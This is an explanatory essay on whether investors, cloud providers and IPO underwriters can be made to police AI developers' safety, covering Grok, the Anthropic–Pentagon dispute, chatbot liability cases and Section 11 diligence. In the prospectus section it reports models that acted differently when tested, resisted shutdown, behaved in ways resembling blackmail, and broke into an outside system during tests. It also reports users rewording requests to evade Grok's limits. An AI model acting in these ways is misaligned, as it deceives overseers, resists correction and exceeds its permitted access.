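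In mid-January, X announced restrictions to stop Grok from undressing real people in images (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Apple's threat probably contributed to the changes that month, but so did governments, several of which were investigating the company. NBC found that users could still get around some of the restrictions by changing their requests.

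Apple is neither an investor in xAI nor its cloud provider, but it controlled distribution that xAI could not easily replace, because the App Store is the main route onto an iPhone. It was also unusually easy for Apple to apply pressure, because it already reviews every update to an app. It could ask for changes, check the next version and ask again, which made it closer to Kraakman's "chaperone" than to a "bouncer". Apple could also judge the problem by using the app, which would not work for a danger that appears only in a developer's private tests.

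The affair also shows that a company may have acted even if it said nothing publicly. In January, an observer would have counted Apple among the companies that did nothing. Other hosts and investors may also have intervened privately, to protect the relationship or avoid embarrassing the developer. A threat that works early may prevent the scandal that would have led journalists to discover it. Public cases therefore probably understate how often partners intervene, though nobody can say by how much. This uncertainty can also benefit a partner that did nothing, because outsiders can't tell whether it acted privately.

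### When the government punished a safety limit

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon reversed the usual roles, with the government pressing a developer to give up restrictions on its technology. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted permission to use it for any lawful purpose.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply-chain risk". The law reserves that label for threats from adversaries, and the government had never publicly applied it to an American company. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had said the designation would require every government contractor to stop using Anthropic's products in any part of its business. Anthropic replied that Hegseth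 had no authority over work unrelated to defence.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all government contractors, and sales through their clouds made up almost half of Anthropic's revenue at the time. If they had accepted Hegseth's reading, they might have had to stop selling Claude, and the government would in effect have used them as gatekeepers against a safety limit.

Microsoft, Google and Amazon all took the narrower reading. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep offering Claude to customers other than the Pentagon, according to a statement quoted by KQ2. *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026) reported similar announcements from Google and Amazon. None of the three defied the Pentagon over its own contracts. Amazon said it was helping customers move their defence work from Claude to alternatives on its cloud, according to The Hans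 India's *Amazon Backs Anthropic AI Despite US Defense Ban*.

Microsoft (2026) went further, submitting a brief on 10 March, a day after Anthropic sued, that asked the court to suspend the designation for existing contracts. Much of the brief concerned Microsoft's own costs. The Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude but gave contractors no time, so Microsoft would have had to find and rebuild every affected product immediately. Microsoft also warned that companies would hesitate to combine their products if the government could suddenly ban one component.

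The brief also supported part of Anthropic's position on the substance. Microsoft wrote that AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance or put the country in a position where machines "could independently start a war". The second limit is narrower than Anthropic's ban, since an autonomous weapon could kill people in a war that humans had started. But few companies with large defence contracts would take even that position in court against the department that awards them.

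Anthropic's investors were more divided, though the evidence about them is mostly anonymous. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) drew on seven people familiar with the discussions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had talked to his Amazon counterpart, Andy Jassy, and the venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq had also been in contact with Anthropic. Some investors had called people they knew in the administration to try to calm the dispute. They told Anthropic that they supported it but wanted a settlement. Some were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

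Investors had commercial reasons both to support Anthropic's stance and to oppose it. The designation threatened the company's sales to businesses, which provided about 80% of its revenue. But Claude had become the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, and some investors thought that Amodei could not give in without alienating employees and customers who admired the stance. Their support is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if a safety limit cost money and nobody outside the company cared about it.

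In a letter of 4 March, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI expressed concern about using the designation in a procurement dispute. The letter did not name Anthropic or endorse its limits, so the members could object to the government's method without having to agree on what the military should be allowed to do with AI.

The support did not end the dispute. A federal district court largely ruled for Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. A divided appeals panel in Washington upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Even if Anthropic ultimately wins, cautious customers might not return.

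The dispute suggests that if a gatekeeper law can force cloud providers to cut off a developer, a government could also use it against a developer it thinks is too strict.

### Anthropic's training delay, and what shareholders can vote on

In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic's partners could protect their own sales by supporting its limits. A decision to slow down is a harder test of their support, because it may reduce their earnings. Anthropic announced such a slowdown at the end of November 2026, delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

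Take-or-pay contracts should limit what the delay costs Anthropic's cloud partners. If Anthropic's minimum payments were spread evenly over each contract, it would owe Amazon about $1.3bn, Google $1.9bn and Microsoft $0.8bn for six weeks, whether or not it trained anything. Anthropic can also use the computers to serve customers during the delay. The partners would lose only what Anthropic would have bought above the minimums.

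As shareholders, Amazon and Google are more exposed. A 1% fall in Anthropic's shares from the offering price would cost Amazon about $1.6bn on paper, more than the six weeks of minimum payments. But neither could have voted against the delay, because their shares carry no votes.

Other investors have votes, but the founders' company can outvote them all, and shareholder proposals in American companies are usually advisory anyway. A large minority vote could still embarrass the board, especially if the company wanted to raise more money.

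Shareholders may have more influence at Microsoft and Amazon, where no founder controls a majority of the votes. They could ask either company to publish the safety conditions in its contracts with developers, or to explain why there are none. Large funds often publish stewardship policies on how they will vote and what they will ask of the companies they own shares in, and they could add this request to those policies.

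A venture firm that signs a responsible-AI pledge has more direct access to a young developer than these funds do, but the pledge doesn't bind the developer unless the firm writes it into the investment contract. Without such a term, the firm can also abandon the pledge as easily as Anthropic replaced its promise to pause.

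## Can investors and cloud providers be held liable under present law?

If one of Anthropic's models caused a disaster, Amazon's shares in the company might become worthless, but Amazon would not normally have to compensate the victims. A company is responsible for its own debts, and its shareholders can lose only what they invested. This rule, called limited liability, lets people put money into a business without having to supervise it.

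Suppliers have similar protection. A business that sells a lawful product or service usually doesn't have to pay for the harm its customers do with it. A victim who wants compensation from a developer's investor or cloud provider therefore has to prove that an exception applies. Most of the exceptions come from state law, so their details vary by state.

### How an investor can become liable

Courts sometimes ignore a company's separate existence and make its shareholders pay what it owes, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), an order from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in a lawsuit over a chatbot, sets out Florida's test. The shareholder must have dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence, and must have used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose that injured the plaintiff.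 Owning all the shares is not enough. One court found complete domination where a parent company paid its subsidiary's bills as they came due, but a plaintiff in Florida would still have to prove the improper purpose. Amazon and Google cannot vote for Anthropic's directors, so a plaintiff would struggle even to show domination.

Control can also make an investor liable without any fraud, if a court decides that the company was acting as the investor's agent. In *A. Gay Jenson Farms v. Cargill* (1981), Minnesota's highest court held Cargill, an agricultural company, liable for the debts that a local grain dealer owed to 86 farmers when it collapsed. Cargill had financed the dealer and bought most of its grain. The court relied on a combination of facts, including Cargill's constant recommendations to the dealer, its right to enter the dealer's premises to inspect and audit, and its power to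 stop the financing.

A gatekeeper for an AI developer would need some of the rights Cargill had over the grain dealer. But Cargill paid for all the dealer's grain purchases and running costs, whereas Anthropic has many suppliers and far more cash than its partners could still withhold from it. A right to inspect safety tests would probably not be enough to make Anthropic the agent of an investor or cloud provider.

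An investor is also liable for harm it causes by its own actions, a rule known as direct participation. *Bestfoods* applied a version of it to parent companies that ran polluting plants. In *Forsythe v. Clark USA* (2007), the families of two workers killed in a refinery fire sued the refinery's parent company, alleging that its budget cuts had made the refinery unsafe. The Supreme Court of Illinois let the claim continue. The parent would not be liable for a tight budget alone, but it could be if it had carried out the cuts through its own specific directions, beyond the control an owner normally exercises. By that standard, an investor would probably not be liable for tying its next payment to a revenue target, but it may be if it tells the developer to skip a particular test to reach that target.

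A company with no duty to protect strangers can still be liable for negligent undertaking if it agrees to do work that it should recognise as necessary for other people's safety, then does it carelessly. The victim must have suffered physical harm, and must show that the carelessness increased the danger, that the company had taken over somebody else's duty, or that somebody relied on the work. Suppose a developer cancels its own test for biological risks because a partner has promised to run one. If the partner runs it badly and the model helps someone make a weapon, the victims might have a claim. Their claim would be weaker if the partner had tested the model only to decide whether to use it in its own products.

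English law may go further. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), the UK Supreme Court let Zambian villagers sue the British majority owner of a copper mine that had allegedly polluted their water. The court said that a parent company might take on a duty by publicly claiming to supervise a subsidiary, even if it never did so. A minority investor has less control than Vedanta had, but one that publicly claimed to oversee a developer's safety could face a similar argument.

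### How a supplier can become liable

The remaining exceptions apply to suppliers as well as investors. To prove aiding and abetting in Florida, a victim must show that someone else committed a wrong and that the defendant actually knew about it and gave substantial help. Being careless or reckless in not knowing is not enough. Routine business services do not count as substantial help.

Component-part liability comes from the law on defective products and can apply even if the supplier did not know about the defect. A company that makes a part is liable if the part was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable for a sound part if it substantially participated in building the part into the finished product, and this made the product defective and caused the harm. A chip maker that sells a standard chip has therefore not participated substantially, but a company that supplies a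 model and helps turn it into an app may have.

### The Supreme Court narrows secondary liability

Aiding and abetting is the exception that best fits a partner that keeps supporting a developer despite a known danger. But since 2023, the Supreme Court has unanimously ruled for the defendant in three cases about secondary liability.

The first case arose from the 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub, in which a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people. A victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google for letting ISIS use their platforms to recruit and raise money. Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), which reproduces the Court's summary, lists six factors for deciding whether help was substantial:

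1. the nature of the act
2. the amount of help
3. whether the defendant was present
4. its relationship with the wrongdoer
5. its state of mind
6. how long the help lasted

Courts weigh a defendant's help and knowledge together, so strong evidence of one can make up for weaker evidence of the other. The companies knew that ISIS used their platforms, but they treated it like any other user, and the family did not allege that ISIS had planned the attack on the platforms. The Court called the companies' failure to remove ISIS "passive nonfeasance", meaning a failure to act. It found no duty to cut off customers who used a service for illegal purposes. Even if the companies had such a duty, breaching it would not have made their distant inaction knowing and substantial help with the attack.

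In the second case, Mexico sued seven American gun makers, alleging that they supplied dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. Federal law protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns, but not if they knowingly broke a law on gun sales. Mexico tried to use this exception by alleging that the gun makers had aided and abetted the dealers' illegal sales. In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Mexico had plausibly alleged indifference at most, which was not enough. Mexico had not named the dealers, and the gun makers sold to distributors, not directly to dealers.

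The justices contrasted the gun makers with a mail-order pharmacy whose conviction the Court had upheld in 1943. The pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, while a typical doctor bought 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, so he received at least 300 times the usual amount of morphine. The pharmacy also gave him discounts, pressed for larger orders and ignored warnings from law enforcement. It had therefore joined in the crime, whereas an ordinary merchant knows only that some customers will misuse its goods.

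The third case concerned Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were downloading music illegally. A jury had awarded music companies $1bn. In March 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that a provider is liable for contributing to copyright infringement only if it intends the infringement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Knowing about the infringement is not enough. A plaintiff can prove intent only by showing that the provider encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but objected that the majority had limited secondary liability unnecessarily and left internet providers little reason to act against repeat infringers.

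| Decision | Law behind the claim | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| *Taamneh* (2023) | A federal law on terrorism | Knowing and substantial help with the attack |
| *Smith & Wesson* (2025) | Federal laws on guns and on aiding crimes | Deliberate help with particular illegal sales |
| *Cox* (2026) | Federal copyright law | Intent that customers infringe |

None of these decisions binds a state court deciding when its own law makes somebody liable for aiding a wrong. *Taamneh* probably matters most in such cases, because the Court interpreted the terrorism law using general principles from state and federal case law. But Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately that the ruling was "narrow in important respects", as quoted by the law firm Akerman. *Smith & Wesson* uses similar principles but depends on a law meant to protect gun makers. *Cox* is the easiest to disregard, because it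 limits a form of liability that courts developed specifically for copyright.

A frontier developer's cloud provider is closer to its customer than any of these defendants were. It knows which company it serves, negotiates a contract with it and may own part of it. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* suggests that Mexico would have had a stronger case if it had given more detail about the relationship between manufacturers and particular dealers. Someone suing Amazon over Claude could give that detail, but would also have to identify a specific wrong by Anthropic and show that Amazon knew of it.

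The Harvard Law Review comment *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) criticises the Court for treating the gun makers' conduct in the case of the same name as a mere failure to act. It argues that companies have no incentive to reduce the harm that a profitable activity causes to others. The same objection applies to a cloud provider that keeps serving a dangerous developer, since it actively supplies computing power every day.

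### The case against Google

The *Garcia* lawsuit tested some of these arguments against Google, which had both financed and hosted Character Technologies, the developer of the Character.AI chatbot app. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using the app in April 2023. He became strongly attached to one of its characters and died by suicide in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

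The founders had built LaMDA, a language model, while working at Google. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its policies on safety and fairness. Some employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. The founders left that November to start Character Technologies, which released its app about a year later. In May 2023, Google agreed to provide the company with cloud services in exchange for a convertible note. In August 2024, Google licensed the company's model in a $2.7bn deal and rehired the founders.

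In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims. At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would justify a trial. The order therefore did not find that Google had done anything wrong.

The court held that Garcia had alleged enough for component-part liability. She alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the model behind the app was first built at Google. She also alleged that the app could not have existed without Google's chips, and the judge treated this as support for the claim that Google had helped to integrate its models into the product. Google would not have supplied a part if Character Technologies had only used technology that Google had made public, like LaMDA.

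The aiding and abetting claim relied on Google's knowledge of the danger. Garcia pointed to the employees' warnings and to internal reports on LaMDA's defects. The judge reasoned that if these allegations were true, Google might have known that Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. The same cloud services could count as substantial help. *Taamneh* did not rule this out, because the social media platforms in that case had offered ISIS the same service as everyone else, while Google's services were available only to sophisticated customers and were "catered to fit Character Technologies' specific needs".

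The court also allowed Garcia's negligence claim to proceed. Under Florida law, a company whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk has a duty to reduce it, but only if the company is in a position to control the risk. The court found that the defendants as a group met this test, but did not explain what Google itself could have controlled. A cloud provider with no right to inspect or delay a model could argue that it could not control the risk.

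### What critics said about the order

Google asked permission to appeal immediately. In a supporting brief, two technology trade groups, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), argued that the judge had misread *Taamneh*. They said Google had offered a general service, and the supposed tailoring seemed to mean only that Character Technologies had chosen and configured tools from Google's public range, as every business customer does. If that were enough, they argued, Microsoft, Oracle, Cloudflare and the payment company Stripe could all be sued over what their customers built. The groups warned that providers, which cannot review how everyone uses their services, might become reluctant to serve such customers.

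*Cox*, decided after the *Garcia* order, strengthens this argument by distinguishing a service tailored to a wrong from one that is not. A provider that arranges its chips to suit a customer has tailored its service to that customer, but not necessarily to any harm the customer does. But a company that receives a convertible note from its customer has a closer relationship with that customer than a mere seller would, and the nature of the relationship is one of *Taamneh*'s six factors. The trade groups' brief did not discuss the note.

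In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the legal blogger Goldman objected to how the order treated Google's knowledge. Google's concerns dated from 2021, before Character Technologies existed. Google or the new company might have dealt with them before the app's release, or Google might at least have believed they had been dealt with. The judge could not consider such evidence when deciding whether to dismiss the case, so the claim could have failed later.

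Goldman also worried that the component-part theory could make any company that lets others build on its model strictly liable for their products. Model makers might respond by offering only their own products, leaving the industry even more concentrated. The order was somewhat narrower than Goldman feared, because it also relied on Google's alleged participation in putting its technology into the app. But the court did not specify how much participation would make a supplier liable, so a cautious supplier might avoid customers that needed a lot of technical help.

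No higher court had to resolve these questions in this case. In January 2026, Google and Character Technologies agreed in principle to settle several lawsuits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The settlement also covered the founders, and the defendants settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*).

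The order can still influence other judges, but they do not have to follow it. It shows that a well-pleaded claim against a cloud provider can survive a motion to dismiss, which puts pressure on the provider to settle, but such a claim could still lose at trial. Google's history with the founders was also unusual, because few cloud providers have developed and refused to release technology similar to what a customer later sells.

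### The claim that Microsoft approved a model after shortened tests

A lawsuit over the death of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, makes a more direct accusation about safety testing. Police said her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a San Francisco state court on 11 December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified Soelberg's paranoid delusions and directed them at her (Fortune, 2025). The claims include product liability, negligence and wrongful death (MLex, *OpenAI, Microsoft face suit over woman's murder by ChatGPT-using son*, 2025).

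The estate alleges that Microsoft approved the release of GPT-4o, the model Soelberg had used, despite knowing that OpenAI had cut its safety testing short. If Microsoft did this through the companies' joint Deployment Safety Board, its approval would be an action rather than a failure to act, and it would have known of a specific breach involving a specific model. Both points would help distinguish Microsoft from the social media companies in *Taamneh*.

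The estate would still have to prove that Microsoft's approval made a difference. If OpenAI could have released GPT-4o without that approval, Microsoft could argue that refusing it would have changed nothing. The estate would also have to show that a longer test would have revealed the danger to someone like Soelberg, and that OpenAI would then have changed the model. Board records could help to show whether OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval, but the other two points depend on what would have happened after a test that OpenAI never ran.

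The complaint also lists unidentified investors as defendants. California lets plaintiffs sue people whose names they do not yet know and add the names later, often after the other side has had to hand over documents. Investors who only bought shares are unlikely to be liable. An investor that had pressed OpenAI to shorten the tests would face a greater risk of liability, because it would have participated directly.

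Soelberg's estate filed a separate federal lawsuit later that month. It concerns ChatGPT's role in Soelberg's death, while the state case concerns its role in Adams's. In March 2026, the defendants asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the federal case because of the state one, according to Courthouse News. The judge refused on 13 April, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle everything, Daily Journal (2026) reported. The state case was therefore still open in mid-April, and the accusation against Microsoft remained unproven.

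### When the investment itself is said to be the help

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI raised the question of whether money alone can count as substantial help. According to the Miami Herald, Musk alleged that OpenAI's leaders had broken their duty to run it as a charity, and that Microsoft had aided them by investing $13bn between 2019 and 2023. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reported that the judge refused to dismiss the claims in January 2026 and sent the case to a jury. Musk sought $150bn in damages for a charitable trust and wanted the court to undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company.

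In May, the nine jurors decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. They therefore never considered whether Microsoft had aided a breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Fortune (2026) reported that the verdict was advisory but that the court also dismissed the claim against Microsoft.

The case leaves open whether investing can make a company liable for aiding and abetting. Even a ruling for Musk might not have helped the victims of a safety failure. Musk complained that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose by taking commercial investment, so Microsoft's money was closely connected to the alleged wrong. The connection is usually looser when a developer skips a safety test, because its investors' money has also paid for salaries, chips and many other lawful things. A victim would need evidence of a closer connection, such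 as a payment that an investor made after learning that the test had been skipped.

### Why a partner might prefer not to know

These cases suggest that a partner can reduce its liability by learning less about a developer's safety. The *Garcia* order contrasts two groups of earlier claims against banks. Claims that a bank had ignored warning signs in a customer's account were too weak. But a claim against Wells Fargo survived because the bank's own investigator had examined a fraudster's accounts and quickly concluded that something unusual was happening, and this investigation was evidence that the bank knew.

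Google refused to release LaMDA partly because its employees had studied the risks, and Garcia used those studies to argue that Google knew Character.AI was dangerous. In *Taamneh*, by contrast, the Supreme Court saw no reason to think the platforms had carefully screened what users uploaded. This helped the companies because it made their relationship with ISIS look distant. CompuServe similarly benefited in 1991 from not having screened its newsletters.

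Suppose one model in ten has a serious defect that will lead to a $1bn claim if the developer releases the model. A cloud provider that never reviews models has a 2% chance of paying such a claim. If it reviews a model, finds the defect and keeps supporting the release, its chance of paying rises to 40%. It could avoid the claim by refusing support, but would lose $300m in profit.

| Provider's choice | Cost if the model is defective | Average cost per model |
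|---|---|---|
| Never review | $20m | $2m |
| Review, but always continue | $400m | $40m |
| Review, and refuse if there is a defect | $300m | $30m |

Even if the review is free and always finds the defect, the provider does better by not looking, unless a passive provider's chance of having to pay rises above 30%. The figures are invented, but current law on aiding and abetting tends to create the same incentive, because it requires actual knowledge and doesn't impose liability for most failures to act.

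Partners have other reasons to test models. A company that sells a model under its own name may be sued over that product, and it also wants to protect its customers. The warning Microsoft published after testing Grok 4 could help it defend against a customer's claim that it hid the risk. But a stranger harmed by someone using Grok through Microsoft's cloud could cite the same warning as proof that Microsoft knew of the risk. The stranger would still have to show that Microsoft knew about a specific wrong and substantially helped with it.

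Not knowing about a defect also protects a partner less if it helps build the product. Component-part liability does not require knowledge, so a company that supplied a defective model could be liable even if it had never tested the model. This gives the partner a good reason to look for defects, though it could also reduce its legal risk by offering less technical help.

Liability for aiding and abetting depends on what the defendant knew when it gave the help. If an investor learns that a developer skipped a test only after making its final payment, it has probably not knowingly helped. An investor with another instalment to pay must decide whether to continue funding the developer. A cloud provider faces a similar decision every day it keeps the developer's machines running, so it has more reason than an investor to avoid learning about skipped tests.

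## Does selling shares to the public make underwriters check safety claims?

Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 makes underwriters, the banks that buy a company's new shares and resell them to the public, liable for false statements in the sale documents unless they can prove that they investigated. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and its other underwriters therefore had a reason to check what the company had written about safety. A cloud provider, by contrast, may be safer in law if it knows little about a developer's tests.

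### What Section 11 covers

Section 11 applies to the registration statement, the document (including the prospectus) that a company files with the SEC before a public sale. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, a buyer can sue if the document contained an untrue statement of a material fact when it took effect, or left out a fact investors needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Buyers cannot sue if they knew about the falsehood when they bought. They don't have to prove that anyone lied on purpose, and in most cases they don't have to show that they relied on the document.

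Buyers can sue the company, its directors, everyone who signed the document, any expert who agreed to be named in it, and every underwriter. The company has no due diligence defence, but an underwriter escapes liability if it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statements were true. The standard is the care of a prudent person managing their own property. For sections that a named expert has certified, such as audited accounts, the underwriter only has to show that it did not believe the expert was wrong and had no reasonable ground to believe so.

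Suppose Anthropic's share price fell to $60 because a safety claim in the prospectus turned out to be false. An investor who paid the offering price of $83 could recover $23 a share. One who paid $97.17, the closing price on the first day of trading, would have lost $37.17 but could recover only $23, because Section 11 damages exclude anything paid above the offering price. The defendants would owe less if they proved that something else, such as a general fall in AI shares, caused part of the loss.

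An underwriter normally cannot owe more than the total offering price of the shares it sold. Anthropic first sold 980 million shares for $81.3bn, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity.”* (2026), and additional shares brought the total to $93.5bn. A bank that sold a tenth of them would have a maximum liability of about $9.35bn. If the share price fell to $60, buyers of the shares it sold would lose about $2.6bn. Defendants are jointly liable, so the bank might also have to pay for losses on shares that other banks sold and then try to recover the money from those banks. If a $10m investigation of the safety claims cut the chance of a $2.6bn loss by half a percentage point, it would save an expected $13m, which is more than it cost.

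Buyers have to sue within a year of when they discovered the falsehood, or should have discovered it, and within three years of the sale. If a developer hid a dangerous flaw that came to light four years after the sale, buyers would be too late to sue.

### The warning signs at WorldCom

WorldCom, an American telephone company, went bankrupt in July 2002 after hiding billions of dollars of costs. Its underwriters had sold about $5bn of its bonds in May 2000 and $11.9bn in May 2001, according to Weil, Gotshal & Manges' *Worldcom And Beyond*. When investors sued them, the underwriters said they had relied on accounts audited by Arthur Andersen.

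In *In re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2004), a federal judge in New York largely refused to rule for the underwriting banks without a trial. Underwriters may rely on audited accounts, but that reliance "may not be blind" (ruling quoted by the law firm Proskauer, 2005). A bank must investigate if it sees a "red flag", a fact that should make it doubt the accounts.

One possible red flag was in public figures. WorldCom's largest expense was the fees it paid other telephone companies to use their networks. It reported spending about 43% of its revenue on these fees, compared with about 47% at AT&T and 53% at Sprint. The judge thought a jury could find this gap suspicious enough that the underwriters had to ask about it, even though an auditor had approved the accounts.

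The banks had also received "comfort letters" from Andersen about WorldCom's unaudited quarterly figures. An auditor does much less work for these letters than for an audit, so the judge held that the letters did not make the figures an expert's statement. The banks still had to prove that they had done their own investigation of the figures.

Underwriters had complained for years that companies wanted to sell quickly and might choose a bank willing to do less checking. The judge noted that the SEC had rejected competitive pressure as an excuse and had reminded underwriters that nobody could force them to proceed before they finished investigating.

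Citigroup had settled for about $2.6bn in May 2004, before the ruling. JPMorgan turned down an offer at that time and settled for $2bn in March 2005, about $630m more than the offer. The settlements totalled more than $6bn, which gives underwriters a strong reason to investigate, although WorldCom's investors had lost far more.

### Checking a safety claim

Safety claims have no equivalent of audited accounts. The law allows engineers and other professionals to be named as experts, so an outside evaluator could perhaps certify a developer's test results in the prospectus. The underwriters could then rely on the evaluator unless they saw a red flag. But the evaluator would become liable to investors, and it might refuse to be named, as the rating agencies did in 2010. If it only sent the underwriters a private letter, a court would probably treat the letter like a comfort letter.

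Without a named expert, the banks have to check the safety claims themselves. They are better placed to do this than a cloud provider because they can demand documents, interview staff and refuse to sell the shares. They would need to hire people who understand safety tests. A red flag might be a developer reporting that its model passed a test for dangerous biological knowledge that similar models from competitors had all failed.

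A specific complaint from an employee could also give underwriters reason to investigate. Direct Message News reported that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 with a warning about the company's direction, and that the investor David Sacks argued the listing "must be paused" until somebody investigated the claims. A careful underwriter would have interviewed the researcher and compared any factual claims with the company's records. Banks keep such work private, so outsiders would probably learn what Anthropic's underwriters did only from a lawsuit.

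The SEC did not check the safety claims for the underwriters either. The cover of Anthropic's filing carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged whether the prospectus is accurate.

### What Anthropic told investors

The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus has about 69,800 words. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compared it with other technology listings and found 50,400 words for the next longest, from the quantum computing company Quantinuum, and 15,600 for Meta. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards. It also warns that:

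- its models have behaved differently when they detected a test
- some have tried to resist being shut down, or behaved in ways resembling blackmail
- its most capable models could give real help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons
- its monitoring does not cover every use of its models
- the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe.

Some of the disclosures concern past events. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that four models reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. A mistake in a test conducted with an outside partner had left the internet connection on. One model found a password, took control of another organisation's system and viewed somebody's personal data. Anthropic suspended some of its cybersecurity tests as a result.

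Almazora describes these failures as previously undisclosed. The company's November announcement that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research also appeared in an amendment to the prospectus. Securities law therefore seems to have led to safety disclosures that voluntary policies had not. The risk section is also longer than in an earlier confidential draft, but it is unclear whether the underwriters, the lawyers or the SEC's staff asked for the additions.

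Anthropic makes fewer promises than warnings. Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading that the company would accept outside evaluators but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic announced that it had unilaterally delayed training its next model. Liability may encourage this kind of caution in making promises, since investors can't sue a company for being safer than it said it would be.

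*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic presented its listing as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. In a letter to investors, the founders wrote that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Selling shares pays for that work, but it also brings in shareholders who may want faster growth. Anthropic concedes in the filing that its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

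On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The signatories objected that Anthropic warns about AI that can improve itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its promise to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

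Even if the critics are right, their objection gives investors little to sue over, because Anthropic disclosed its plans for self-improving AI. Mowshowitz describes them as the core of the business plan in the filing.

### Which statements a court could test

Anthropic stated in the filing that it had delayed the initial training of its next model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft. A court could check this against the company's training records, and a cloud provider's power and billing data might help. If the training had gone ahead during that time, the statement would be false, and investors could sue if it was also material.

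By contrast, Anthropic wrote, "We believe that frontier AI companies must invest in safety and alignment". A court would probably treat this as an opinion. Under *Omnicare*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision, a company can break the law by stating an opinion it doesn't hold, or by leaving out facts about the opinion's basis when the omission makes it misleading. Either would be hard to prove here, because Anthropic clearly invests in safety and the sentence doesn't say how much is enough. Courts usually dismiss claims over even vaguer phrases, such as the "commitment" to safety and responsibility on the cover, because no reasonable investor would rely on them.

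The founders' letter says that Anthropic held back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors" (quoted in Gadinis, 2026, *Berkeley Law professor*). Investors could check whether the company delayed the release and what that cost, but whether the safeguards were satisfactory is partly a matter of judgement.

A warning can also mislead if it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. Google's parent, Alphabet, agreed in 2024 to pay $350m to settle a suit of this kind. The suit concerned a privacy flaw that Alphabet had already found when it referred investors to its general warnings. This may be why Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

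### Why a warning protects the seller

Section 11 compensates people who bought shares, not people harmed by the company's products. If one of Anthropic's models caused $200bn of damage to outsiders and the share price fell from $83 to $43, buyers in the public offering would lose about $45bn.

| Who loses | Recovery under Section 11 if the prospectus warned of the danger | Recovery if it hid the danger |
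|---|---|---|
| Share buyers, $45bn | Nothing | Up to $45bn |
| Outsiders, $200bn | Nothing | Nothing |

An underwriter has to check that the prospectus is accurate, not that the models are safe. If it discovers weak safeguards, it can protect itself by having the company add a paragraph about them to the prospectus. This costs much less than delaying the sale until the company improves the safeguards.

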